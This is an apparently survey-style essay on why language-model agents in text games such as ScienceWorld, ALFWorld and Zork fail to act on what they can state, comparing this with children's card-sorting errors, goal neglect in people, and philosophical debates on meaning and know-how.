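Kumar and colleagues, whose Claude agent came close to the maximum score in simplified ScienceWorld, wanted to know whether agents play better with a separate record of what is known and what is uncertain. They call this record a belief-based world model. A program, handwritten for each environment, reads every reply and tracks where the agent is, what it is holding and which places it has searched.

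The program also gives each place a probability *b* of containing the object the agent needs. At the start, all the places where the simulator could have put the object are equally likely. If the agent searches place *s* and finds nothing, *b*(*s*) becomes zero, and the probability of every other place *r* becomes

*b*(*r*) / (1 − *b*(*s*))

For example, if an egg could be in any of five places, each has a probability of 20 per cent. After the agent finds one empty, each of the other four has a probability of 25 per cent.

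The agent can type a question such as "query where is egg" instead of a command. The answer goes into its context, and asking does not use up a step. Kumar and colleagues combined this record with their checker for impossible commands and tested the combination with three models and two prompt styles. It improved scores or saved steps in every case, including in ScienceWorld, where the only benefit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a small saving in steps because it had little room to improve.

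To test whether the record helped simply by acting as a memory, the researchers built a version that reported only what the agent had already seen, and tried it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. This version helped in some settings, so poor state tracking was part of the problem, but the full record consistently did better. The full record added knowledge of where each simulator can place objects, which the researchers took from the simulator's rules. In ScienceWorld, a query can return a single room with a probability of 100 per cent, so the agent no longer has to search for the right room.

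One ALFWorld game shows why an agent might need this help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, but the egg was already there. With only the checker, Claude searched the fridge and countertops, then shelves, cabinets and drawers, and ran out of steps. Some of these places can never contain an egg in ALFWorld. The search failed because Claude relied on knowledge that was right for real kitchens but misleading in the simulated one. With the record, Claude got a list of possible places, tried the more sensible ones first, asked again, and found the egg.

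### Warnings about the next mistake

Wang and colleagues, who ran the repeated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, built a second model that warns the agent when it is about to make a mistake. Before each proposed command runs, this model, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, processes the history and the command. If it predicts no problem, the command runs. Otherwise it describes the problem and how to avoid it, and the agent can keep or change its command. The system then removes the warning from the context so that it doesn't affect later steps.

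To train the second model, the researchers ran Claude three times on each of 708 training tasks. Another copy of Claude compared successful and failed runs of the same task, marked the steps where the failed run went wrong, and wrote the warning that would have helped. The second model learned to reproduce these warnings. It then trained further alongside the agent, with a reward whenever the agent completed the task.

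The table compares this method with other kinds of help for the same Claude agent in ScienceWorld.

| Help for the agent | Tasks completed per run (%) | Completed in at least one of three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 66.8 |
| Prediction of the next reply | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| Prediction of the rest of the episode | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| Prediction up to the next sub-goal | 67.6 | 79.0 |
| Advice before the task | 69.2 | 79.3 |
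| Solution to a similar task | 70.2 | 78.6 |
| Warnings | 71.4 | 84.5 |
| Warnings, after further training | 78.9 | 87.5 |

The warnings raised Claude's success rate by 24 points in the end. A solution to a similar task raised it by nearly 16 points without a second model. This suggests that much of what Claude lacked was ordinary information about ScienceWorld, such as the expected steps and wording, which a single example can provide. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the strongest models already reason and plan well but fail because nobody has taught them how a particular environment behaves.

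A prediction of the environment's next reply helped least, even though it led the agent to change its command more often than a prediction up to the next sub-goal did. A single reply often reveals too little to be useful. When the agent leaves a room, for instance, the reply describes the next room but doesn't indicate that the agent will need the thermometer it left behind.

Of the predictions that led the agent to change its command, 77 per cent were warnings of failure or lack of progress, compared with 29 per cent of those it disregarded. The agent did nearly as well with only these warnings as with every prediction. It did clearly worse with only the other predictions, although it received them more often than the warnings, so the benefit did not come simply from having a second chance to choose.

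It is still unclear how much of each warning Claude already knew. If asked whether its proposed command would work, Claude might sometimes have given the same warning, and those cases would be knowing-doing gaps. But the trained second model also improved the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, none of which were used in its training. This suggests that the models lacked information. Models from different companies apparently run into many of the same problems in ScienceWorld, as one would expect if the problems came from the environment's own rules.

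### Learning to predict the simulator's replies

If a model fails because it cannot predict the effects of its commands, training it to predict them should improve its play. Several recent training methods rely on this idea. In September 2026, Che and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that rarely completed an experiment in ScienceWorld.

In the standard training, the model reads a task, the history and a command, reasons about what will happen, and predicts the environment's reply. It gets a reward if the prediction is close enough to the real reply. A second copy trained on shuffled replies, so its predictions had to match real replies from different situations. A third copy got its rewards from coin flips. None of the copies practised choosing commands during this training. The table shows how they did in ALFWorld when the prompt listed the possible commands.

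| Training | Replies predicted correctly (%) | Tasks completed per attempt (%) | Completed at least once in 64 attempts (%) | Steps where no command took effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| Correct replies | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 |
| Mixed-up replies | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 |

Correct information about the environment accounts for only a small part of the gain. In the first two rows, the success rate more than triples after training to predict the world. But the copy trained on mixed-up replies got 89 per cent of the same improvement while becoming much worse at prediction, and the copy trained on coin flips got 73 per cent.

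When the prompt described the command formats but did not list the possible commands, the copy trained with correct replies completed 9 per cent of its attempts, compared with about 14 per cent for each of the other two trained copies. In ScienceWorld, the copy trained with mixed-up replies predicted only 10 per cent of replies correctly, but it solved 29 of 200 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, six more than the copy trained with correct replies.

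The researchers also compared the copies at 710 fixed moments in ALFWorld games. Each copy assigned a probability to the true reply to a command and to a false one. The ratio of the true reply's probability to the false one's was, on average, nearly 10,000 times larger for the copy with correct replies than for the copy with mixed-up replies. Yet after reasoning, the two copies chose similar commands. This is a more direct test than a success rate, and it suggests the extra knowledge barely affected what the model did.

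One episode shows how loosely the model's predictions and actions were connected. The copy with mixed-up replies was standing at an open microwave, holding an apple it had to heat. It wrote that using the microwave would not work because there was no apple inside. It considered the stove, then decided to try the microwave "just in case", which heated the apple. This is the reverse of a knowing-doing gap, since the model took the right action after predicting that it would fail.

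Training on coin flips could not teach the model anything about microwaves, but it may have helped by changing the model's habits. Each flip makes some of the text the model has just written more likely and the rest less likely. All the trained copies repeated themselves less. In the games with a list of commands, repeated cycles took up 25 per cent of the untrained model's steps and 2 per cent of the steps of the copy trained on coin flips. The trained copies also seemed to compare more options and change their minds more often. The evidence for this is weaker, because another language model counted the cases, and an independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 that it had labelled as a change of mind.

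The audit by Che and colleagues shows that a model can learn a fact about its environment and improve at its tasks in the same training, even though the fact contributes little to the improvement. Studies that report only scores before and after training cannot rule this out. The audit does not show that knowledge is useless for action, because it tested only one kind of knowledge, the immediate reply to a command, in a small model from 2024. Predictions of the next reply were also the least helpful kind for Claude, a far stronger model, and predictions further ahead helped it more.

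### Training on the tasks themselves

The most direct remedy is to let a model practise. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The methods included copying 200 successful episodes by a stronger model, Qwen-Plus, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which has a model attempt the same task several times and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that went better than average.

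Their own method, State2State, trains the model before it practises on the tasks. A program first takes random actions in the environment and saves the replies it receives. The model then starts from the same position and has to bring about one of those replies. In ALFWorld, for instance, it might have to get the simulator to describe a mug being put on a desk. It earns a reward only if the reply matches exactly. No person has to write a task or show the model what to do, so the model can practise using the environment without learning what the benchmark's tasks require.

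The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over tasks similar to those in training and tasks chosen to differ from them.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | ScienceWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 75.2 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| State2State | 44.9 | 77.2 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| 200 successful episodes | 66.1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| GRPO on tasks | 86.1 | 92.4 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
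| State2State, then GRPO on tasks | 92.0 | 97.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 |

After practising the tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-5.2 in ALFWorld and about as well in ScienceWorld. GPT-5.2 completed 77 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, without any training there, and 49 per cent of the ScienceWorld tasks. The small model very probably had no more knowledge of housework or science than GPT-5.2, so its advantage came from practice in the environment.

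State2State helped little by itself in most cases, and the smaller model got slightly worse in ScienceWorld. It helped mainly after the model had also practised the tasks. The model evidently had to learn what a task required, such as when to use ScienceWorld's "focus on" command, as well as how to operate the simulator. The order of training also mattered. When the smaller model copied the successful episodes, then trained with State2State, then practised the tasks, it completed 65.9 per cent of the ScienceWorld tasks, the best result in the study.

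Most of these gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks in the same environment. After GRPO, the smaller model completed 86 per cent of both familiar and unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. In ScienceWorld, it completed 51 per cent of familiar tasks and 48 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

A more elaborate training method, GiGPO, gives finer rewards within an episode. The smaller model averaged 54.8 per cent in ScienceWorld with GiGPO, compared with 49.6 per cent with GRPO. Nearly all of the gain was on familiar tasks, where the success rate rose from 51 to 60 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, it rose by one point, or 4 tasks out of 400. Finer rewards may therefore have helped the model learn the training tasks more thoroughly without making it much better at new ones.

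Transfer to a different environment was weaker still. Lei and colleagues trained the smaller model on ScienceWorld's tasks before its usual training on ALFWorld. This raised its final ALFWorld average from 86.1 to 86.9 per cent, equivalent to two more tasks out of 274. State2State training in ScienceWorld instead raised it to 89.4 per cent, or nine more tasks than without it. These differences are small, but the design may hide some transfer, since all the models then trained on ALFWorld and could catch up. Testing a model in ALFWorld straight after it had trained in ScienceWorld would be more informative.

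### Was the knowledge already there?

Training the smaller Qwen3 model to copy only 200 successful episodes nearly doubled its success rate in ScienceWorld. Two hundred episodes are far too few to teach a model school science, so most of the scientific knowledge it used must have come from its earlier training. It may also have already known how to do the experiments and needed only a little more training to act on that knowledge.

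But the episodes are enough to teach a model a lot about ScienceWorld, because the rooms, types of action and types of task are always the same. A model that copies a successful attempt at boiling water learns where the stove is, how to word each command and when to use "focus on", none of which is in a science textbook. The weak transfer to ALFWorld fits this explanation, because a general improvement in acting on knowledge should have helped there as well. The large benefit that Claude got from one solution to a similar task, without any training, also fits.

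Training with coin-flip rewards gives the best evidence that the model already had some of the ability it needed. When the untrained Qwen2.5 model had to write its own commands in ALFWorld, 98 per cent of its steps had no effect, although its prompt described every form of command. After this training, the figure fell to 56 per cent. The rewards gave the model no information about which commands work, so it must have been able to write valid commands more often than it did. The training texts contained real commands and replies, which may have had some influence, but much of the improvement seems to have come from better use of information already in the prompt.

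This is close to a knowing-doing gap, but it concerns the wording of commands more than household knowledge, and nobody separately asked the untrained model which command it should enter. The trained model still failed at about 86 per cent of its attempts, so training solved only part of the problem.

The balance probably depends on the model. Small models seem to make errors that almost any training can reduce, such as repeating themselves and ignoring the required format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained most from information about the environment. If these explanations are right, training can improve performance a lot while leaving the knowing-doing gap almost unchanged. *PaperGuide*, which did measure the gap before and after training, found that it narrowed only modestly.

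## Do people also state a rule and fail to follow it?

Young children, patients with frontal lobe damage, and sometimes healthy adults can state a rule but fail to follow it. In the best-known experiment, three-year-olds correctly answered questions about a new card-sorting rule but kept sorting by the old one. Later studies suggest that the questions were easier than the sorting. Many tests of language models have the same problem. There is much less evidence on how well people play text adventures.

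### A new rule for the same cards

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, an experimenter marks one tray with a picture of a blue rabbit and another with a red boat. The child sorts red rabbits and blue boats, so every card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces the shape game and repeats the new rule before each card. A red rabbit now goes with the blue rabbit.

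*The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reviews the early results, including a 1995 study in which every child sorted all five cards correctly by the first rule. After the switch to a second rule, 65 per cent of the children aged three to four failed, while 75 per cent of five-year-olds passed. In 89 per cent of cases the child got all five cards right or all five wrong, so the failures were mostly consistent rather than occasional slips.

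In 1996 Zelazo, Frye and Rapus questioned children who were still sorting by the old rule. When asked where the boats and the rabbits go in the shape game, the children nearly always pointed to the correct trays. But when the experimenter then told them to play the shape game and showed them a rabbit, nearly all of them sorted it by colour.

The same thing happened when the children had sorted only one card by the first rule, so long practice was not the cause. It also happened when they kept their hands still and answered aloud. One child said that rabbits went in Ernie's box in the shape game, and then said that a red rabbit went in Big Bird's box.

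The mistake can return weeks later. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, tested 62 bilingual children aged three to five, then tested them again after a week or a month with only the second rule. Of the 29 children who had failed to switch at the first visit, 20 failed again. All 62 answered the rule questions correctly, so at the second visit 32 per cent (20/62) knew the rule in that sense but did not follow it. It is less certain that the first game caused the later failures, because every child had played it and some might have sorted by colour anyway.

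### Was the question easier than the sorting?

A child can answer "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" just by finding the tray with a truck on it. Sorting a card with a red truck is harder, because its colour matches the other tray. Munakata and Yerys (2001) therefore asked "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?", and children often answered wrongly. *When seeing is knowing* (2012) reports that children who failed at sorting relied on the pictures on the trays to answer the usual questions, and guessed when they could not see the pictures.

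These objections are serious because many children who could state a general rule about trucks may not have known where this red truck belonged. Paglieri and colleagues' *NetHack* quiz has the same weakness.

An experiment with a puppet supports the objections. Jacques and colleagues (1999) had children watch a puppet sort the cards and judge whether it sorted them correctly. A child who knew the correct tray but could not resist an old habit should have noticed when the puppet made the mistake. Instead, the children approved when the puppet kept to the old rule and objected when it followed the new one. Their judgements closely matched their own sorting, so they seem to have been wrong about what to do, rather than unable to do it.

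Zelazo and Reznick (1991), in *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, found a different mismatch in even younger children. They tested children aged about two and a half to three on whether things belong inside or outside a house. The younger ones could often say that a snowman belongs outside but could not reliably put its picture in the box for outside things. By 36 months, children did equally well at both. Reminders of the rules did not help children of about 32 months, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. But sorting required more than answering the question, because the child had to combine the fact with the rule to choose a box.

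### Why the old rule wins

Psychologists disagree about why three-year-olds don't switch. Zelazo and colleagues propose that children know both pairs of rules but do not connect them through a higher rule, such as "if this is the shape game, use the shape rules", and so default to the pair they used more recently. To support this, the researchers found that children usually did well with four rules at once as long as no card fell under two conflicting rules. A simple limit on how many rules a child can remember would not explain this result.

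Morton and Munakata (2002) explain the failure in terms of two kinds of memory. Sorting by colour leaves a lasting bias towards colour, and the child has to keep the new rule active to overcome it. Morton and Munakata built a small neural network with both kinds of memory. When its active memory was weak, the network kept using the first rule. When they strengthened the active memory, it switched to the new rule. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that children's brains work this way.

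Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond instead blame attention, which stays on the feature that used to matter. In their experiment, 78 per cent of children aged three to four sorted correctly after the switch if they first had to name the card's relevant feature. Towse and colleagues (2000) found a smaller effect. Among the children who had failed, about a third succeeded once they had named the feature. Perner and colleagues suggest that young children do not yet understand that one object can be described in two ways, such as "a red one" and "a rabbit".

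Most children switched when the second game used new colours and new shapes, but they often failed when only the shapes were new. This suggests that they were still following a specific rule, such as "red ones go here", and not just paying attention to colour in general. However, children also struggled when the colours changed and the shapes stayed the same. Zelazo and colleagues infer that ignoring the shapes in the first game made it harder to sort by shape in the second, so the old rule's strength is only part of the explanation.

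### Instructions that slip the mind

Some patients with frontal lobe damage say what they should do but act otherwise. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, describe a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he kept cutting and said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." This is a clearer knowing-doing gap than the card sorting because he stated the right action for that moment and did the opposite, but it is a single clinical observation.

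In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) use "goal neglect" to mean disregarding a requirement that one has understood and remembered. They found it in some healthy people as well as in patients. It was more likely when a task was new, gave little feedback about errors and made several demands at once.

Their letter-monitoring task works as follows:

1. The screen shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT".
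2. Ten pairs of letters or numbers appear, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The participant reads aloud the letters on the chosen side and ignores the numbers.
3. A plus sign appears for 0.2 seconds, meaning "watch the right side", or a minus sign, meaning "watch the left".
4. Three more pairs appear.

Participants who show goal neglect keep reading from the original side after a sign to switch. Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) gave versions of this task to 151 younger and 92 older adults in three experiments (*Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*). Every participant could repeat the instructions after practice and again after the task, so forgetting the rules cannot explain the neglect.

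The explanation is disputed. Duncan and colleagues connect neglect to general intelligence, the factor that makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They think a requirement controls behaviour only if the frontal lobes activate it. Duncan's group later found that people neglected the sign more often when they had received more instructions at the start, including ones for a separate part of the task. The effect was larger in people with lower scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

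Iveson and colleagues found that fluid intelligence made little difference to how often people neglected the sign, however many instructions they had. Among older adults, those who processed information more slowly neglected the sign more often, and showing the pairs faster increased neglect. These effects of speed raise doubts about how far the letter task measures a knowing-doing gap. A person can know what a plus sign means and still not register it in time, and nobody stopped the sequence to ask participants which side they should be watching.

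### People playing text adventures

These comparisons include only one measured game of *Zork I* played by a person, from Affine Layer. The player had a guide but could not search the web, and scored all 350 points in 360 actions. The game took about half an hour, an average of five seconds per action.

Even this player made two mistakes that Affine Layer calls embarrassing. The player tried to light a candle with an unlit match. Any adult knows that this won't work, so the player either briefly failed to use that knowledge or forgot that the match was unlit. The player also typed "take air pump", which evidently did not work, so people have trouble with the parser too. The player still finished, whereas most of the models did not recover once something went wrong.

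One person's play with a guide does not show how well people play without one. In Aiken's informal event, newcomers got about as far in an hour as most of the models did. *Playing With AI* had no human players, and Gerrits acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether completing 10 per cent of *Zork* is a failure or a reasonable result in a difficult game. ChatGPT kept returning to actions that had failed, as with the empty mailbox. Gerrits assumes that a person of any skill would not do this, which is plausible, but he did not test it.

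The length of the games makes it difficult to compare people and agents fairly. Even at a minute per command, a person would reach the 500-step cap in *TextQuests* in a little over eight hours. Many of the games would probably still be unfinished, since one game can take more than 30 hours.

The scores for Jericho, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld in earlier sections are also shares of the maximum, not comparisons with people. A person new to ALFWorld would also have to discover the one-object limit, so some failures in these environments could be common among people too.

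### Where the comparison holds

Children and language models can both repeat an outdated action while correctly answering a question about the right one. A single card is enough to establish the old rule for a child, and the smallest model Schmied and colleagues tested often repeated whatever action filled its history. Stating the relevant information also helps both. Naming the card helped many children switch, and JEV chose better when its own correct answers were in its context.

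Conditions that encourage goal neglect are common in text environments, which are often unfamiliar, give vague feedback and require a player to keep several goals in mind. Biondo (2018) found that long practice combined with rare critical events predicted more errors in people, especially late in the task. An agent that has walked through dozens of ordinary rooms before it needs its lantern is in a somewhat similar position, though its errors may have a different cause.

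### Where it breaks down

Most children outgrow the card-sorting error within a couple of years, though not all at the same age. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, 5 of 20 three-year-olds switched successfully, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds. A trace of the difficulty remains in adults. In *Not Quite as Grown-Up as We Like to Think*, Diamond and Kirkham (2005) found that the first sorting rule still affected how fast adults responded after a switch.

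Healthy adults show goal neglect in the letter task when the signs appear for only a fifth of a second. A prompted agent in a text game is not under time pressure, and its instructions usually remain in its context, where it can consult them before every command. Its failure to follow them therefore needs an explanation other than slow processing.

Some models repeat a failed command dozens of times, and the limited evidence suggests that this is also unlike ordinary human play. Patients with frontal lobe damage are a closer parallel. Some draw dozens of circles when asked for one, and many keep sorting cards by an old rule after the tester tells them their choices are wrong.

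Past actions may also affect children for longer than they affect prompted agents. Many of the children whom Garcia and Dick tested made the same mistake a month later, although they had presumably seen other coloured objects in between. A prompted agent without saved notes has a record of its earlier actions only in its context. Researchers can remove that record by starting a new conversation and so test directly whether it caused the mistake, which they cannot do with a child.

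## Does failing to act show that a model does not understand the words?

A model's failure to act on an instruction is usually weak evidence that it doesn't understand the words, because a strict parser, a hidden rule or a lost object can cause the same failure. A high score can also be weak evidence that a model does understand them. In one experiment, trained agents did as well in text games after researchers replaced all the words with meaningless codes. Understanding here means grounded semantic competence, which is mastery of words that includes connecting them to the objects, actions and effects they stand for.

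### The argument and its premises

Suppose that a model playing ScienceWorld has to heat some water. When someone asks how to do this, it correctly explains that you put the water in a pot, put the pot on the stove and turn the stove on. In the game, it wanders around the house and never heats the water. One could argue as follows:

1. Anyone who understands "heat the water" can act on it in suitable conditions.
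2. The model states the procedure but does not act on it.
3. Therefore, the model does not understand "heat the water".

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises leave open whether the conditions were suitable. Let *U* mean that the model understands the phrase, *C* that the conditions are suitable, and *A* that the model heats the water. The first premise is then

(*U* and *C*) → *A*

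If *A* is false, at least one of *U* and *C* must be false, but we cannot tell which from the premise alone. The argument therefore works only if the conditions were suitable. The first premise is also about ability, which a single failure does not disprove, since a model that heats the water in seven attempts out of ten can evidently do it.

The model's correct explanation of the phrase is some evidence that it understands the phrase. To support the conclusion that the model does not understand, its failure to act has to be stronger evidence than the explanation.

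Earlier results suggest that the conditions were often unsuitable for showing what a model understood. GPT-4o completed more than half of its ALFWorld tasks in one set-up and none in another. If it had not understood words like "clean" and "mug", it should have failed in both. A small Qwen model completed more ALFWorld tasks after training with coin-flip rewards. Such rewards can't teach a model what "heat" means, so misunderstanding the word probably didn't cause its earlier failures on the tasks it gained. Hints that taught GPT-5 no English nearly doubled its progress in the Infocom games.

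Failure can still be evidence, and probability theory gives a way to judge how strong it is. The odds that a model does not understand change as follows after a failure:

new odds = old odds × P(failure | no understanding) / P(failure | understanding)

Failure at a very hard game reveals little about whether a model understands the words. As an invented example, suppose that a model without understanding would fail a task 95 per cent of the time, and that a model with understanding would still fail 60 per cent of the time because the environment is difficult. Someone who starts with even odds should be 61 per cent sure after a failure that the model does not understand (0.95/1.55), but 89 per cent sure after a success that it does (0.40/0.45). The example assumes that an agent without understanding would rarely succeed, which is false for some agents.

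### Can a model learn meaning from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains.

Their best-known illustration is a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never seen a coconut, and its skill with the word would not help it pick one out from a group of objects.

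On this view, a model trained only on text does not understand "heat the water" even if it heats the water every time, so its failure in a game adds little evidence that it lacks understanding. Gerrits relies on this view in the introduction to *Playing With AI*, where he cites Bender and Koller for the claim that language models lack genuine understanding. He does not derive that claim from his *Zork* results.

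Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked about concrete objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. A text game is a harder test because the commands must work, not just sound plausible. But a model's success would not always refute the original argument, which is about systems trained only on form. GPT-4, for example, was trained on images as well as text, so the argument does not directly apply to it.

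Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They would also recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass, because they know a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this account, a word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, the way its concept relates to other concepts. A model can learn many of these relations from text because the people who wrote the text used them.

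A model that correctly explains how a stove heats water has grasped much of the conceptual role of "heat". If it then fails to heat the water, it still has part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the word "water", which had a meaning before anyone discovered that water is H₂O, though the discovery enriched the concept. They accept that models lack parts of what people know, including the ability to simulate the effects of their own behaviour on their surroundings. Text games require this ability at nearly every step, so a model could do badly at them and still grasp much of what the words mean.

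Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that relations between concepts are enough for meaning. Many different networks of concepts could be consistent, so something has to connect at least part of a network to the world. They distinguish five senses in which researchers use "grounding", and think the problem of meaning depends on referential grounding, which links a representation to the thing it is about. The other four senses are linking a word to sensory experience, linking it to other words, linking it to a database of facts, and establishing a shared understanding between speakers.

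Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can meet the two requirements for referential grounding. The first is a causal connection that carries information from the thing to the representation of it. This connection can be indirect: most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, and a model learns from human text in a similar way. The second requirement is a function that the representation can fulfil or fail to fulfil. Coelho Mollo and Millière find one in training with human feedback, where people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness. They argue that this training gives the model the function of producing answers that fit the facts, so a false answer fails to fulfil it.

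If this account is right, an error in a game does not show that the words are meaningless to the model. A prey animal may often react to a predator that isn't there, but its internal state still represents a predator. By the same reasoning, a model that looks for its matchbook in the wrong room has a false belief about the matchbook, which it could not have if the word stood for nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and they think grounding alone is probably not enough for understanding.

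The disagreement is also about whether each speaker must personally connect words to the things they refer to. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learned from, much as people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. It also reports that language researchers were about evenly divided in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

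### When the world itself is text

The octopus could not find the coconut because it had only the cable. In a text game, a coconut is an entry in the program's list of objects, and players can reach it only by typing commands and reading replies, so a model has the same access to it as a person. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, already worked in a world of this kind. It followed English instructions about simulated blocks, and it needed no camera because its code specified which features of that world words like "red" and "block" stood for.

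A lack of senses therefore cannot by itself explain why models fail in *Zork* or ALFWorld. It may still contribute, because the games' authors wrote for people who have walked through houses and climbed stairs, and who may find it easier to picture and remember a route. But an agent doesn't need a body to work out from a series of failed commands that it has to put down the cup before it can take the mug.

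Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, call a model "functionally grounded" in an environment if its internal processing of words matches how the environment works, so that it can use the words to predict and control what happens there. The definition suits these worlds because the environment may consist only of text. It strengthens the argument about heating water but narrows its conclusion. A model that persistently fails to act on "heat the water" in ScienceWorld is not functionally grounded there, though it might be in another simulator.

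Carta and colleagues tested whether practice can produce such grounding. They used Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in a text version of a grid world where the player finds, moves and unlocks things. The prompt listed six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", along with the goal and recent observations. The model assigned each command a probability, and reinforcement learning adjusted these probabilities based on whether the model reached its goals.

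The model succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes after 250,000 steps of practice and in about 90 per cent after 600,000. A version that kept almost nothing of what Flan-T5 had learned from text was still below 20 per cent after 1.5 million steps. The model had evidently learned something useful from text, but it needed practice to apply it.

The researchers then changed the words without changing the tasks. Unfamiliar object names, such as "tree", had no effect on the model's success, and invented names, such as "faze dax", reduced it by only 13 per cent. The model had apparently learned to use the descriptions of where things were. But when the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87 per cent, to 12 per cent. The untrained model succeeded 1 per cent of the time with the synonyms, so training had carried over to them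 a little. Although Flan-T5 can translate simple French sentences, the trained model succeeded only 2 per cent of the time when the researchers translated the simplest task into French, compared with 30 per cent for random choices.

Carta and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the wording of the commands. A person who understood "go forward" would also understand "move ahead", so this model understood less than its 90 per cent success rate implied. The model was small and trained on a few commands, and larger models may transfer better. But the result shows that an agent can use a word effectively in one environment without mastering it more generally.

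### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose distinction Ruoss and colleagues applied to chess, argued that knowing how to do something cannot be a matter of knowing facts about it. If acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, then considering that rule, which a person can also do intelligently or stupidly, would require considering another rule, and so on without end. Someone can therefore know all the rules of a skill and still not have the skill.

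Ryle's view allows for a model that can recite a procedure but not carry it out, and it does not imply that such a model fails to understand the words. Most people understand "juggle five balls" but cannot do it. The first premise of the argument is therefore false for difficult skills. Heating water takes little skill in a real kitchen, but it is more like juggling in ScienceWorld, where the player has to find a container, word several commands correctly and notice when the stove is broken.

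Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride one. You also have to think of this way practically, in a manner that can guide action, rather than just recognize it from a description. They hold that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play the piano, so someone can have know-how without being able to use it.

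On Stanley and Williamson's view, a model that can explain circuits but doesn't know that it must type "metal fork terminal 1" lacks a fact. This fits many of the failures in ScienceWorld, where a strong model did well once its prompt contained a worked example. It fits less well when an agent correctly identifies the next move and then makes a different one. Stanley and Williamson could reply that the agent knows the fact but does not think of it practically, while Ryle would say that it lacks a skill. We cannot tell from a game score which description is right. On either view, a person may understand an instruction and be unable to carry it out.

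### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction when a machine fails at something people can do.

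One of his examples comes from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this might only mean that they cannot control their hands well. When researchers showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. This test did not depend on hand control, and it showed that they knew something about falling objects.

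In a text game, a model may know what to do but fail because the parser rejects its wording, just as a baby may know something but lack the hand control to show it. A fairer test would list the valid commands or give a reason for each error, then check whether the model still fails. When GPT-6.1 could pick ALFWorld actions from a list, it nearly always chose correctly, so it is hard to argue that it does not understand household instructions.

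Comparisons can also be unfair if they overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Taking a low score in *Zork* as a sign of misunderstanding risks this mistake, since the newcomers in Aiken's test, who presumably understood every word, did about as well as most of the models.

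However, we should not attribute every failure to performance limits. Firestone describes a project that tested whether chimpanzees fail to learn language only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since he still failed when he didn't need to speak, it is more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the competence.

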